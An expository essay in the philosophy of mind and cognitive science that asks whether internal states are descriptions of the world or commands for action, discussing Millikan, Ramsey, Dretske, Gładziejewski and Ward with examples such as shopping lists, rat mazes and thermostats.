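# Internal Representations as Descriptions of the World or as Controls for Action

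## What it means for an internal state to describe or to direct

In cognitive science and the philosophy of mind, an internal representation is a state inside a system that stands for something else, usually something outside the system. Psychologists explain why a person goes to the hall closet by citing a belief that the umbrella is there. Some cells in a rat's hippocampus, a brain region important for memory and navigation, fire when the rat is in a certain place, and many neuroscientists hold that these cells represent places. Roboticists store maps in their machines, and researchers who study trained neural networks look for patterns of activity that match concepts. States like these both depend on the world and shape what the system does next.

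Because internal states both describe the world and direct action, theorists have understood them either as descriptions, which can be true or false, or as something closer to instructions or control settings, which the system carries out or fails to carry out. Philosophers call the first kind descriptive or indicative representations, and the second kind directive or imperative representations.

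### One list, two uses

The philosopher Ruth Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, explains the difference between describing and directing with a grocery list, an example she takes from Elizabeth Anscombe. A shopper uses the list "butter, eggs, rice" as instructions for what to buy, and someone taking inventory afterwards can use the same list as a record of what is in the bag. If the bag holds margarine and no butter, the shopper's mistake is in what they bought, but for the person taking inventory the mistake is in the list.

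The paper with its ink marks is the vehicle, the physical thing that represents. Its content is what the marks mean on a given use, either "buy butter" or "there is butter in the bag." The shopper and the inventory-taker are consumers, the philosophers' word for whatever uses a representation to do its own job. A separate word for the vehicle is useful because, as Martínez (2025) points out in *Mental Representation*, researchers often need to talk about a state before they have decided what content it carries, or whether it carries any.

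If the shopper memorises the list, the vehicle becomes an internal state of her brain. An internal state is any measurable condition inside a system, and most such conditions represent nothing. Few scientists would say that the colour of a neuron stands for anything, to take one of Martínez's examples. The consumer also changes, from a person reading a piece of paper to another part of the shopper's brain, perhaps the part that steers her towards the dairy aisle.

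In Anscombe's original example, a man goes round a town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe* gives the passage in full. If the man buys margarine instead of the butter on his list, he cannot correct the mistake by changing the word on the list, as the detective could if he had written "butter" by mistake. Philosophers now call this a difference in direction of fit, and the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* explains that the detective would correct his list, while the shopper would correct what is in his basket. A mismatch with the world is a fault in the representation if it is descriptive, but a reason to change the world if it is directive.

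According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Anscombe's point was that a person can know what happens in two ways, by recording it or by intentionally doing it. She was not writing about beliefs and desires, and the encyclopedia says people began crediting her with a theory of mental states with John Searle in 1975. That later reading is the relevant one for internal states.

### Accuracy, satisfaction and error

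Every descriptive representation has an accuracy condition, which is the way things must be for it to be accurate. "There is butter in the bag" is accurate if and only if there is butter in the bag. A directive representation has a satisfaction condition, which is what must come about for it to be satisfied. An instruction to buy butter is satisfied if the shopper buys butter. "Accurate" applies more widely than "true". A belief is true or false, but a map or a visual experience of a strawberry as red can also be accurate, and a map can be more or less accurate.

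Philosophers disagree about whether a representation's direction is part of its content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Representation* describes the traditional account, in which believing that Elvis is dead and desiring that Elvis be dead are two different relations to the same mental representation. The content is neutral, and the direction comes from the attitude the person takes to it. Millikan denies that content is neutral. She treats it as an aspect of the attitude, so the shopper's list and the inventory have different contents even though they consist of the same words. The choice between these views makes little practical difference for written words, since anyone can read "butter" first and ask about its purpose afterwards. A firing neuron has no words to read, so a scientist has to work out its direction together with the rest of what it represents.

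A theory of representation also has to allow for error. In the nineteenth century, Franz Brentano noticed that thoughts can be about things that do not exist, and Millikan concludes from this that any such theory must centrally explain misrepresentation. William Ramsey's *Representation Reconsidered* (2007) gives a reason from scientific practice. Researchers posit representations partly to explain why a system behaves badly, by showing that it acted on a false one. Ramsey argues that if a technical notion of representation made misrepresentation impossible, the states it picked out would not be representations.

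The requirement that a representation can fail is harder to meet than it looks. Martínez illustrates this with a toy theory that nobody holds, on which a state represents whatever causes it. Suppose red walls normally cause a certain visual state, and a white wall lit by a hidden red bulb causes the same state. Intuitively, the viewer is mistaken about the white wall. But on the toy theory the state means "a red wall, or a white wall under a red light", so it is correct both times. Any cause would become part of the state's meaning, so the state could never be wrong. The same problem arises for directives. If an instruction meant whatever it brought about, "buy butter" would be satisfied even if the shopper responded by buying margarine.

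The most popular solution appeals to biological function. For Millikan, the proper function of a type of thing is, roughly, what past things of that type did that explains why they keep being reproduced. The heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why there are hearts, so a heart that thumps without pumping has malfunctioned. A thing can have a function it rarely performs. Most eyeblinks keep nothing out of the eye, but keeping things out is still the function of the reflex. So a state can be in error most of the time and keep its content. On this account, a directive representation has the function of guiding its consumers to produce its satisfaction condition, as a blueprint guides a builder. Desires qualify even though most may go unfulfilled and some, such as the desire to square the circle, cannot be fulfilled.

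Directive representations can also go wrong in a way that has no exact counterpart in descriptive ones. Martínez notes that a command may be one that nobody should obey. If a shopper follows a list exactly and brings home peanuts for a guest with a peanut allergy, the shopper has satisfied the list, but the instruction to buy peanuts was a mistake.

### The job description challenge

Everyone agrees that the examples so far are representations. There is no such agreement about states inside a brain or a machine, and Ramsey thinks scientists now apply the term far too freely. He complains that in many theories "representation" has come to mean little more than an inner state that has effects. He therefore poses what he calls the job description challenge, which is to state in computational, mechanical or physical terms what a state has to do in a system to function as a representation there.

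Ramsey uses the analogy of a pump. Suppose a biologist claims that some structure in an organism is a pump but, when asked how it works as one, answers that it absorbs a chemical. A pump has to move material from one place to another, so a theory in which the structure only absorbs, as a sponge does, does not describe a pump. Similarly, a state that fires whenever a certain stimulus is present may only be relaying a signal. As Ward (2026) observes in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge* when setting out Ramsey's argument, immune cells respond reliably to infections, but nobody concludes that they have the job of representing infections.

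The challenge is difficult because ordinary representations, such as maps and shopping lists, represent something to a person who can read them. If a theory puts a reader inside the head, that reader's understanding needs explaining just as much as the thinking it was meant to explain. But if the theory describes only causes and effects, it is unclear why anyone should call the result representation. Ramsey believes that theories which treat thought as computation over symbols avoid both problems, while most of the newer theories built on neural networks and brain dynamics do not. He raises the same challenge against Millikan's notion of a consumer. It is clear enough what it means for an animal to use a sign, but he says her account leaves it mysterious what it means for one part of a brain to "consume" a state of another part. He concedes, however, that her account allows a reading that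 would meet the challenge.

Robert Rupert, whose objection Ward reports, rejects the terms of Ramsey's challenge. He argues that a scientific term need not match the everyday notion, and that simple detectors can be genuine representations when they are part of a cognitive system. His first point has some merit, since physicists did not have to respect the everyday meaning of "force" or "work". But much of the interest in finding representations in a brain or a network comes from what the ordinary word implies, above all that the system could be mistaken about something. Anyone who redefines the term has to show separately that those implications still hold. Ward objects that nearly all of Ramsey's examples are descriptive, so the challenge has to be posed again for states that direct.

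Meeting the challenge is a different task from explaining where a representation's content comes from. Ramsey illustrates the difference with a compass. The needle's position depends on magnetic north, and this dependence gives it its content. The compass functions as a representation because somebody uses the needle to find out which way is north. A person could fully understand the magnetism without knowing what the compass was for.

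### Three questions in one

To ask whether internal states are descriptions or controls is therefore to ask three questions at once.

Scientists often argue about the content of internal states. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, mentions two such disputes. One is over whether certain neurons that respond to other animals' actions represent the goals of those actions or only the movements. The other is over whether infants represent what other people believe or merely keep track of what those people do.

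Another question is what gives the state that content. Causes, structural resemblances, evolutionary history and use are all candidates, and Shea says there is no agreed answer. Even those who appeal to function disagree about whether to focus on the mechanism that produces the state or the one that uses it, called the consumer. Martínez describes Millikan's approach, in which the consumer determines the content, as the mainstream one. Others, including Fred Dretske, start from the mechanism that produces the state and from what the state has the function of indicating.

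The remaining questions are which other parts of the system respond to the state, what they do as a result, and whether the system thereby uses the state as a representation.

An answer to one of these questions does not settle the others. Millikan's example is the belief that there is an umbrella in the hall closet. Its content is purely descriptive, since the belief is true if the umbrella is there and false if it is not. Yet on her account it has that content because of its use. The belief guides the believer's decisions, and there has to be an umbrella in the closet for that guidance to succeed in the way the system was designed to succeed. The uses vary, since the believer may fetch the umbrella to keep off the rain or may infer, without going anywhere, that Susan has returned it. A ship's compass also has descriptive content, but its dependence on magnetic north fixes that content,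 and its use is to steer.

Evidence that a state drives behaviour does not show that it is a command, because beliefs also drive behaviour. A reliable correlation between a state and some feature of the world does not show that any part of the system uses the state as information about that feature. Inferring a state's content from its use requires a premise about how use determines content, and that premise is disputed.

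### The picture under dispute

Much of cognitive science has assigned descriptions and directives to separate stages. On this view, perception builds a model of the surroundings, thought uses the model and the system's goals to reach a decision, and action carries it out. The best-known theory of the perceptual stage is David Marr's, who worked on vision at MIT in the 1970s. His book *Vision*, published posthumously in 1982, drew many scientists into the field, according to Penguin Random House's page for the book.

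In *Visual Information Processing*, Marr defines vision as the construction of efficient symbolic descriptions from images of the world. When someone looks at a mug on a table, the visual system builds three representations in turn. The "primal sketch" makes explicit the changes of light intensity in the image and their local two-dimensional layout, such as the edge where the mug's rim meets the background. The "2½-D sketch" adds the depth and orientation of the visible surfaces relative to the viewer. The "3-D model" describes the mug's shape independently of viewpoint. The system can then recognise the mug by comparing this shape with stored shape descriptions, moving from the general to the specific.

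None of these representations contains an instruction. Marr and Nishihara, in *Representing shape for recognition*, require vision to produce a description "useful to the viewer", but the use they analyse is recognition, and they leave what the viewer does with the mug to a later process. Millikan describes how such a process would work in a chick that hears a hen's food call. The chick would form the belief that food is over there, retrieve its desire to eat, draw a practical inference from the two, and act on the conclusion. She thinks it more likely that the call connects directly with action, and that it describes and directs at once. The philosopher Andy Clark goes further and objects to dividing the mind into perception, cognition and action.

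Explanations of how a fielder catches a ball can differ greatly in what they require the fielder to represent. The fielder might estimate the ball's starting position and acceleration, compute where it will land, and run to that spot. Martínez describes an alternative in which the fielder runs so that the ball appears to move at a constant velocity, and arrives in the right place without ever representing the ball's position.

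## Description: correlation, shared structure and use

Whether a fielder's brain represents the ball's position depends partly on what it takes for any state to describe something. Philosophers have said that a state describes whatever it reliably correlates with, shares a structure with, or helps the system to act on. Each of these answers has problems on its own, and the more developed theories combine them.

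### What a state correlates with

David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel identified cells in the visual cortex that fire when an edge of a certain orientation appears in view. Neuroscientists commonly say that such a cell represents the edge, because its firing is a reliable sign that the edge is there. Researchers look for the same kind of correlation in artificial networks by using probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a property from a network's internal states.

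Fred Dretske's *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) made this idea precise. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* explains, Dretske began with a connection drawn from the mathematical theory of information, where other theorists had begun with causation. Rupert (2018), in *Representation and mental representation*, sets out the definition. Let v be the activation of some unit in the system, and let i be a condition in the world. Then v carries the information that i obtains if

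P(i | v) = 1,

which means that i is certain to obtain whenever the unit is active. If a unit in a farmer's brain usually responds to cows but occasionally to horses, it carries only the information that there is a cow or a horse, or whatever else can set it off. Like the toy theory about red walls, this leaves no room for error, so Dretske did not think that carrying information was enough for representation.

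Dretske's solution was to add learning. Suppose the farmer fetches a milking stool when the unit fires. If the animal is a cow, the farmer gets milk, and the brain strengthens the link between the unit and the action, which doesn't happen if the animal is a horse. The unit comes to control the action because it has indicated cows, and so it acquires the function of indicating cows. From then on, if a horse makes the unit fire, the unit misrepresents the horse as a cow.

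Dretske also wanted content to make a difference to behaviour. An opera singer's high note can shatter a glass, but the meaning of the words has nothing to do with it, and the content of a brain state might likewise have no effect on behaviour. Dretske conceded that the unit's physical properties set off each movement, but he argued that the brain connected the unit to that movement because the unit indicated cows.

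Ramsey (2007), in *The receptor notion and its problems*, calls states of this kind "receptors" and argues that they are not representations. One of his counterexamples is the firing pin of a gun, which moves reliably when someone pulls the trigger and is in the gun because it does. The pin therefore correlates with a condition and has a function that depends on the correlation, yet nobody thinks it represents that someone has pulled the trigger. Gładziejewski, in *Action Guidance is not Enough, Representations need Correspondence too*, reports Ramsey's conclusion that receptors only pass an effect along, so they work more like gear wheels than like maps or fuel gauges.

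Someone who thinks receptors are representations might answer that a neuron, unlike a firing pin, is useful because of the information it carries. Ramsey replies that this would be a real difference only if something could infer the state of the world from the state of the neuron, and only a full-blown thinker could do that. If scientists have no good reason to call receptors representations, they may do so out of habit. In *Demands on a representational theory*, the opening chapter of his book, Ramsey compares the practice to Copernicus keeping the solid spheres that were supposed to hold the stars as they circled the Earth, even though the stars no longer moved in his system.

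Rupert thinks the objection proves too much. Electrostatic forces play a part in how cells transcribe DNA, and the same forces are at work almost everywhere else, but biologists do not conclude that nucleic acids are an illegitimate category. Something common can do a distinctive job in the right setting. Rupert proposes that a detector is a mental representation if it meets three conditions:

- It belongs to an architecture, an organised system of interacting parts, that explains intelligent behaviour.
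- It contributes to that behaviour partly by tracking the very things the behaviour concerns.
- Its role depends on distinctively cognitive processes, such as backpropagation, a learning method that adjusts the connections responsible for an error.

A firing pin belongs to no such architecture and owes nothing to such processes.

The edge-detecting cells are Rupert's best example. Their firing is an early step in a long process that builds a partial model of the scene. Because the visual system can represent edges, it can represent a table, and the person can then put a coffee cup on it or push it against the door to keep out intruders. Rupert also allows that a representation can be wrong. Suppose a unit tracks a man called John and helps to produce the greeting "Hi, John", and the person one day says it to a stranger called Tom. A scientist could avoid attributing an error by deciding that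 the unit represents "John or Tom". Rupert compares this to overfitting in statistics, because the new description fits the greetings so far but would probably predict later ones badly.

In a related reply, *Representation Re-construed* says that it would be absurd to claim that rusting iron represents the presence of water and oxygen, but that cognitive scientists probably don't use the notion of a receptor so loosely.

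Rupert's analogy with DNA is a good answer to the complaint that correlations are everywhere, but a weaker answer to the complaint that receptors are only relays. Two of his three conditions concern the detector's surroundings and the processes that shape it, and a relay could meet both. The example of the table is more persuasive because the cell's signal contributes to many different actions. It could not be a command to perform any single one of them, so it is natural to say that it describes an edge. If a receptor only ever triggers one response, its correlation with a stimulus leaves open whether its signal is a description, a command or just a link in a causal chain.

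### What a state shares structure with

A street map describes a town without reacting to it. Its marks are arranged in the same way as the streets. In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested that minds work similarly, and that an organism with a "small-scale model" of reality in its head could try out alternatives before acting. Philosophers call such models structural representations. Ramsey accepts them as genuine representations, although he denies that receptors qualify.

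The mathematical notion of a homomorphism makes "matching" precise. Let M be the set of marks on a map, and write L(x, y) when a line joins marks x and y. Let T be the set of places in a town, and write R(p, q) when a road joins places p and q. A function φ that assigns a place to each mark is a homomorphism if, for all marks x and y,

L(x, y) implies R(φ(x), φ(y)).

An isomorphism is stricter. It pairs the marks and the places one to one, with none left over on either side, and the implication also holds in reverse. Morgan (2013), in *Representations gone mental*, argues that homomorphism is probably the better notion for representation. One advantage is that a representation need not be a perfect copy of its target.

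Suppose a town has roads from the station to the market, from the market to the bridge, from the bridge to the museum and from the museum to the harbour. A visitor's map has four dots, a, b, c and d, with lines joining a to b, b to c and c to d. Let φ assign the station to a, the market to b, the bridge to c and the museum to d. Every line on the map corresponds to a road, so φ is a homomorphism. It is not an isomorphism, because the map omits the harbour. A visitor new to the town can trace the lines from a to d and work out that the way from the station to the museum goes through the market and over the bridge. Now suppose the printer mistakenly adds a line from a to d. No road joins the station directly to the museum, so φ is no longer a homomorphism and the map is inaccurate, whether or not anyone ever relies on that line.

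Shared structure is too easy to find to explain representation by itself. The same map also fits the town backwards. If a is the museum, b the bridge, c the market and d the station, every line still corresponds to a road. It also fits any four neurons connected in a chain. Morgan makes this point with the New York subway map, which might match the connections among some of the reader's own neurons but surely does not represent them. The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised an older objection, that everything resembles itself but representations do not normally represent themselves. A map in the brain also has no maker who can settle what it represents, as a paper map does.

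Ramsey answers that the behaviour that scientists want to explain determines what the map represents. If they posit a map to explain how a rat finds its way home, it is a map of the rat's surroundings. Morgan objects that rats' maps would then have had no definite content until scientists studied the rats. He finds a better answer in the work of the psychologist C. Randy Gallistel. For Gallistel, a system A represents a system B if A is homomorphic with B, if causal influences from B establish and maintain this match, and if A connects with motor control so that it can guide the animal's behaviour towards B. These conditions rule out the stray matches, but only by bringing back causal dependence on the target and adding a requirement about use.

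Morgan then argues that structural representations, properly defined, are no different from receptors. A thermometer can count as both, because the height of its column correlates with the temperature and the order of the heights matches the order of the temperatures. Morgan thinks the two seem different only because people confuse structural representations with the mental models involved in memory and imagination, which a person can use when the thing represented is absent. He also claims that plants have structural representations, so having one is not a sign of having a mind. If he is right, Ramsey cannot consistently accept structural representations and dismiss receptors.

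Craik's suggestion was about models that an organism has before it needs them, and experiments provide evidence that animals do store information this way. In 1930 the psychologists Edward Tolman and C. H. Honzik published a study of rats in a maze. *Discovery of the Learning/Performance distinction*, a summary of the study, describes three groups of hungry rats. The first group found food at the end of the maze every day, the second never did, and the third did only from day 11. Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze* adds that each rat had one trial a day.

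Tolman and Honzik counted the rats' wrong turns. The rats that always found food made fewer and fewer errors over the first ten days, while the other two groups improved only a little. On day 12, after a single trial with food, the third group performed as well as the rats that had found food every day, and it continued to do so. If rats learned a maze only because food strengthened the correct turns, the third group should have improved gradually from day 11, as the first group had at the start. Tolman and Honzik concluded that the rats had already learned the layout of the maze but had not used this knowledge until they had a reason to.

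The result is good evidence that the rats had stored information about the maze before they used it to choose a route to food, but weaker evidence about the form of that information. A rat that had learned only which turns led to dead ends could have improved just as suddenly, without anything like a map. Brain recordings provide more direct evidence about the form, such as recordings of grid cells, which fire when an animal is at regularly spaced locations.

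Still, whatever the rats had stored was not an instruction to run to the end of the maze, since for ten days they did not run there efficiently. The same information helped them once they had found food there. A description can help an animal in this way because its accuracy does not change when its uses do. The structural account explains how a state could have that kind of accuracy, although on Gallistel's version the state must also be able to guide behaviour.

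### What a state is used for

In *A Brief Introduction to the Guidance Theory of Representation*, Rosenberg and Anderson (2004) object that causal theories pay too much attention to how the environment affects the organism. They begin with what representations do for the organism, which they think is to guide its actions. In their definition, a token T represents an entity E for a subject S, in given circumstances, if and only if S standardly uses T in those circumstances to guide its actions with respect to E.

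Most of the theory explains the terms in this definition. A token guides a subject by making its features available to the systems that choose between actions or between ways of carrying them out. The subject uses the token "standardly" if the subject has a lasting conscious preference or a conditioned reflex to do so. An action is taken "with respect to" E if, for example, the subject is trying to change E and is monitoring it for results. Cognitive processes such as checking a fact count as actions if they ultimately help to direct movement, so a representation need not lead directly to movement.

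Rosenberg and Anderson's main example is a computer about to print a document. It reads strings of characters on its disk that identify the printer and the protocol for communicating with it. The strings represent the printer because of how the computer uses them. They would represent it even if a random number generator had produced them, as long as they directed the computer to the right machine. On this theory, a representation needs no causal history connecting it to its object.

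The theory also explains error in terms of action. In *Affordances and Intentionality*, Anderson and Chemero (2009) imagine that the last four characters of such a string cause the computer to send a staple command to a printer that has no stapler. They take the error to consist in guiding an action that fails because of that guidance, although it is natural to say that the string inaccurately describes the printer as having a stapler.

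This makes it hard to see how a state could be wrong when the action succeeds. Roberts (2009) raises an objection of this kind about misrepresentation in perception in *Guidance, Selection, and Representation*. Anderson and Chemero discuss Roberts's example, an experiment with the Titchener illusion, in which two discs of equal size look unequal because of the circles around them. The experimenters told participants to pick up the left disc if the two looked the same size and the right disc if they looked different. The participants' choices showed that they were subject to the illusion, but they opened their fingers to fit the disc's actual size and grasped it successfully.

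Anderson and Chemero reply that there were two actions and two representations. An inaccurate representation guided the choice of disc, and an accurate one guided the grasp. They add that an inaccurate representation can guide some actions successfully. A real counterexample would have to be a representation that was inaccurate even though every action it supported would succeed.

The reply works for the discs, but beliefs that have little to do with movement are harder for the theory. Rosenberg and Anderson say that a cognitive action fails if, among other things, it confirms a representation that is in error, so their definition of error refers to error. They call this a recursion and deny that it is circular, but the recursion has to end, presumably in actions whose failure does not depend on a further error. It is not obvious that every false belief about the distant past leads to such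 an action.

Mark Bickhard reaches a similar view by a more radical argument. Bickhard and Richie (1983), in *On the Nature of Representation*, criticise the assumption that representation is basically encoding, a correspondence between elements in the system and things in the world. Suppose two people agree that the number 7 will stand for butter. The code works because both of them can already think about butter. If they explain what 7 stands for by using another representation, that one needs explaining in turn. If they use only 7 itself, they can say only that 7 stands for whatever it stands for. Bickhard and Richie conclude that an encoding always presupposes someone who can already represent what it encodes, so although encodings exist, they cannot be the basic kind of representation.

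This argument is strong against the view that correspondence alone is enough. It is weaker against Dretske, who gives an account of how a unit acquires the function of indicating cows. A scientist giving that account has to know what a cow is, but the brain containing the unit does not need to know beforehand.

In Bickhard and Richie's alternative, a system acts on its surroundings, and its internal processes end in one of several possible outcomes. The outcome indicates that the surroundings were of a kind that produces it, and the system can use that outcome to select a further action without any other information about the surroundings. Gładziejewski illustrates interactivism, Bickhard's later version of the theory, with a bacterium that can swim or tumble. Swimming helps keep the bacterium alive when it is moving towards more sugar, and tumbling helps when it is moving towards less. An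 internal state that makes one of these actions available implicitly represents that the conditions for that action's success are met.

Bickhard claims that this explains how an animal can discover its own errors. If an action fails, the conditions it presupposed did not hold, and the animal can detect the failure. Bickhard argues that on a correspondence theory, the animal would have to compare its representation with the world. It would need a second representation to do so, and a third to check the second.

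### Why guidance may need correspondence too

Gładziejewski agrees that representations guide action but denies that guiding action is enough to make something a representation. He compares three people who have to cross an unfamiliar city. One follows a local resident, another follows a trail of little red balls, and the third uses a map. Something guides each of them, but he says only the person with the map is directly guided by a representation.

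He thinks the difference is that this person's success depends on a match between the map and the streets. He therefore proposes a two-factor theory, in which a representation must guide action with respect to its target, and its success must depend non-accidentally on a structural similarity between the vehicle and the target. One can test for this dependence by changing the match and seeing whether success changes too. Moving the red balls would also send someone the wrong way, but the balls are part of the route, whereas the map is a separate object that may or may not match it.

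Gładziejewski's main counterexample to interactivism is a simulated agent that Randall Beer described in 2003. The agent has a neural network as its controller and evolved over many simulated generations. Circles and diamonds fall towards it, and it has to catch the circles and avoid the diamonds. Beer found no internal states that systematically and exclusively varied with either shape, and no model of the surroundings. But some patterns of activity could lead to catching or avoiding, and either action could fail. By Bickhard's criteria, those patterns represent the conditions for success. Gładziejewski thinks it more sensible to conclude that the criteria are too loose. He also does not think that the ability to notice failure would help, since a failed action reveals a false representation only if a representation was guiding the action.

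He raises a similar objection to the guidance theory, and Anderson and Chemero seem to concede part of it, since they deny that everything that guides action is a representation. Gładziejewski replies that they must then explain what else is needed. He discusses one of Anderson and Rosenberg's examples, a group of cells in the frog's optic tectum, a visual region of the midbrain. These cells respond to flies and similar small moving objects and make the frog snap. Anderson and Rosenberg say that the cells represent flies, partly because of their decouplability, meaning that their activity need not be tied to a particular stimulus or response. Gładziejewski regards the mechanism as a reflex, and the cells as receptors that happen to guide action.

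Gładziejewski's own test may not support him here. He reports that if experimenters remove the tectum on one side, the fibres from the eye eventually connect to the remaining side, and the frog snaps at the place where a mirror image of the fly would be. He compares this to a rearranged light switch. But the frog's errors have a spatial order, which suggests that its success normally depends on a match between positions in the tectum and positions in front of the frog, and that the operation changed this match. If so, the tectum might represent where the target is, even if nothing in it represents the target as a fly. One would expect such cases if Morgan is right that receptors and structural representations are the same. The two-factor theory still improves on guidance alone, but it may exclude fewer simple mechanisms than Gładziejewski hopes.

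Like Millikan's account of the belief about the umbrella, these theories explain content partly or wholly by use without turning descriptions into commands. Suppose the bacterium swims while the sugar is decreasing. If the state that caused this were a command to swim, the bacterium would have satisfied it. But on Bickhard's account the state is in error, because the conditions in which swimming helps were absent. Similarly, the string on the computer's disk is wrong about the printer even if the computer does exactly what the string leads it to do. If some states are commands, that must be because the system uses them in a more specific way than just to guide what it does.

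## Direction: when a state that causes behaviour counts as a command

Many states cause behaviour without commanding anything. The heart's contractions distribute oxygen and nutrients around the body, but it would be odd to say that the heart orders the blood to distribute them. Ward takes this example from the philosopher Carolyn Price and adds one of her own. A spinal motoneuron is a nerve cell that connects the spinal cord to a muscle. When it fires, the muscle becomes more likely to contract, and a physiologist can explain why without mentioning a command.

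Ward calls a state a trigger if it reliably causes a specific behaviour but does not function as a representation. A trigger is the counterpart of a receptor, which reliably responds to a specific condition. She takes no side in the dispute over whether receptors are representations, but she thinks a theory of directive representation fails if it counts triggers as commands.

### The challenge for directive states

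An account of directive states therefore has to meet Ramsey's job description challenge as well. Ward uses "directive state" for any state that shapes what a system does, whether or not it represents anything, and asks which of these states are representations. A good answer should fit familiar examples, such as the blueprints builders follow and the footprints painted on the floor of an airport body scanner, where travellers put their feet. It should also count intentions and desires as representations, but not heartbeats.

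She argues that the existing answers suit only descriptions. One is that a state represents a thing by tracking it, but an intention to build a shed can't track the shed, which doesn't exist yet. Another is that a state stands in for a thing in reasoning, as when someone imagines how to pack a box before packing it. It is less clear what a command would stand in for. Ramsey suggested to Ward that a system might conclude either that the box matches the imagined one or that it should make the box match. She grants that this may be the best way to extend the idea to commands.

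Other philosophers appeal to decouplability, which means that one thing can vary independently of another. They do not all have the same two things in mind, and Ward separates several versions:

| What is decouplable | From what | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An internal state | A particular stimulus | Someone recognises a bagel in dim light, or imagines one |
| An action | A particular stimulus or state of the world | A dog comes when called on one day and stays put on another |
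| A controller | The real environment | The system that controls an arm runs on a simulation of the arm |
| A behaviour | Its function | Someone raises an arm to greet a friend, or to shade their eyes |
| An internal state | A particular behaviour | Someone who wants an ingredient buys it, or borrows it |

Tyler Burge's theory of perception, in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), relies on internal states being independent of particular stimuli. As a friend walks away, the friend's image on the retina shrinks, but the friend does not seem to get shorter. Burge calls this perceptual constancy, the capacity to represent something as the same despite significant changes in how it stimulates the senses. He thinks constancy distinguishes perception from merely registering stimuli. But he defines constancy in terms of representing, so he does not offer it as an independent test for representation.

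Ward's general lesson from this kind of constancy is that calling a state a representation helps to explain a system when the state keeps something constant while other things change. In perception, the internal state stays the same while the stimulus changes. That constancy belongs to perception, so it cannot be what makes a state a command, and a theory of commands needs something else that stays the same.

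### One outcome, many behaviours

Ward proposes that a directive state is a representation if and only if it makes a specific causal contribution to an outcome and could do so through different behaviours.

Her main example is a state in a monkey's premotor cortex, a brain region involved in preparing movements, that causes the monkey to grasp an object. The monkey may use different combinations of fingers or start with its hand in a different position, and activity further downstream compensates if the object is slippery or awkwardly shaped. These occasions share no single movement, but each ends with the monkey holding the object. Saying that the state represents grasping helps to explain how the monkey succeeds in such varied circumstances. A motoneuron, by contrast, can make its muscle contract in only one way, by firing and releasing a chemical where the nerve meets the muscle. Once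 a physiologist has described that process, calling it a command explains nothing more.

To count as a command, a state only has to be capable of producing the same outcome through different behaviours. Suppose a monkey grasps everything in the same way all its life, but would have used other fingers if it had lost one. Ward counts its premotor state as a representation. So recordings of a monkey's ordinary movements may not show whether a state is a command or a trigger. An experimenter would have to change the circumstances, for example by blocking the arm's usual path, and see whether the monkey still reached the same outcome.

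The requirement of a specific contribution prevents states that help with almost every action from counting as commands for each one. A contribution is causally specific, roughly, if fine-grained changes in the state produce fine-grained changes in the outcome. Some states of the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, maintain posture and balance. Nobody can throw a ball without them, but they do not represent "throw the ball", because disturbing a person's balance may spoil a throw without selecting a different one. These states might still represent another outcome, such as staying upright, if they achieve it through different muscle movements.

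Ward applies the criterion to whole people as well as to brain regions. Someone who intends to get the last ingredient for dinner might go to a shop, ask a neighbour or look in the garden. The criterion also fits a flashing yellow traffic light, because drivers can be cautious by slowing down, listening for other cars or holding a foot over the brake. It fits a drill sergeant's "about turn" less easily, because that is clearly a command but seems to leave the soldiers only one thing to do. Ward could answer that soldiers turn in slightly different ways depending on how they are standing, but the criterion would then depend heavily on what counts as a different behaviour.

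### Price's alternative: one behaviour, many functions

In *Functions in Mind* (2001), Price also asks what scientists gain by attributing directive content, but she concentrates on why a behaviour is appropriate. Raising an arm has no single function, so to explain why it was appropriate on a given occasion, we have to mention the goal the person represented. Blood flow always has the same function, so that function is enough to explain it. Ward finds more than one theory in Price's discussion. On one reading, a system has directive content if it selects movements that serve different functions on different occasions.

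Ward objects that this condition ignores what happens inside the system. Some bacteria move by whipping a long thin tail called a flagellum. The same whipping may take a bacterium away from danger, towards food or towards light, so it serves different functions at different times. On this reading of Price, directive representations must control the flagellum, however simple the bacterium's internal workings. But a system could surely make one movement for several purposes without representing any of them. The objection is convincing, because the challenge was to say what a state does inside a system, and knowing that a movement serves several purposes does not tell us that.

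Another reading of Price avoids the objection by also requiring that different internal states prompt the movement on different occasions, and that the movement's function depend on which state prompted it. Price's example is the dance that a honeybee performs to direct other bees to nectar, with different dances for different locations. Because of the wind, the same flight movement might take a bee to different locations on different days, so its function depends on the dance that prompted it. Ward agrees that the dance is a directive representation, but for the opposite reason, which is that one dance can bring bees to one place through whatever flight movements the wind requires.

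Price and Ward disagree about an animal that has an internal system for returning to its birthplace to mate. Its movements always serve the same function, so Price sees no need to say that the system represents a goal. Ward imagines that one state makes the animal swim when in water and fly when in the air, always towards its birthplace. She thinks this state could be a directive representation, and she does not see why its status should depend on whether the animal has other states that cause the same movements. Her account is more plausible here, because the function explains why the animal evolved to go home but not how it does so from both water and air.

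### A thermostat and a reflex

The criterion excludes the states of some simple devices. The Watt governor regulates the speed of a steam engine. As the engine speeds up, two spinning arms rise and partly close the valve that admits steam. Ward concludes that the angle of the arms does not represent how far the valve should open, because the arms can move the valve only through one mechanical linkage. The same reasoning applies to a thermostat in which a metal strip bends as the room cools, closes a circuit and turns on the heating. The closed circuit is a trigger because it can turn on the heating in only one way.

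The setting on the thermostat's dial, by contrast, seems to meet Ward's criterion. Suppose the thermostat controls both a heater and an air conditioner, and someone sets it to 20 degrees. The setting leads to heating on a cold day and cooling on a hot day, and either way the room ends up at 20 degrees. The setting's contribution is also specific, because a small turn of the dial changes the final temperature by a small amount.

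This is not obviously a mistake, because people treat the setting as an instruction, and it can go unsatisfied, for instance if someone leaves a window open and the heater cannot keep up. But the person who turned the dial can interpret it, and Ramsey's challenge was to explain how a state could represent something without an interpreter. If a spring of fixed stiffness determined an animal's body temperature in the same way, by making the animal shiver or sweat, it would also meet the criterion. Yet a biologist could explain the spring's effects in purely mechanical terms. Anyone who doubts that the spring represents a temperature will think the criterion is still too broad.

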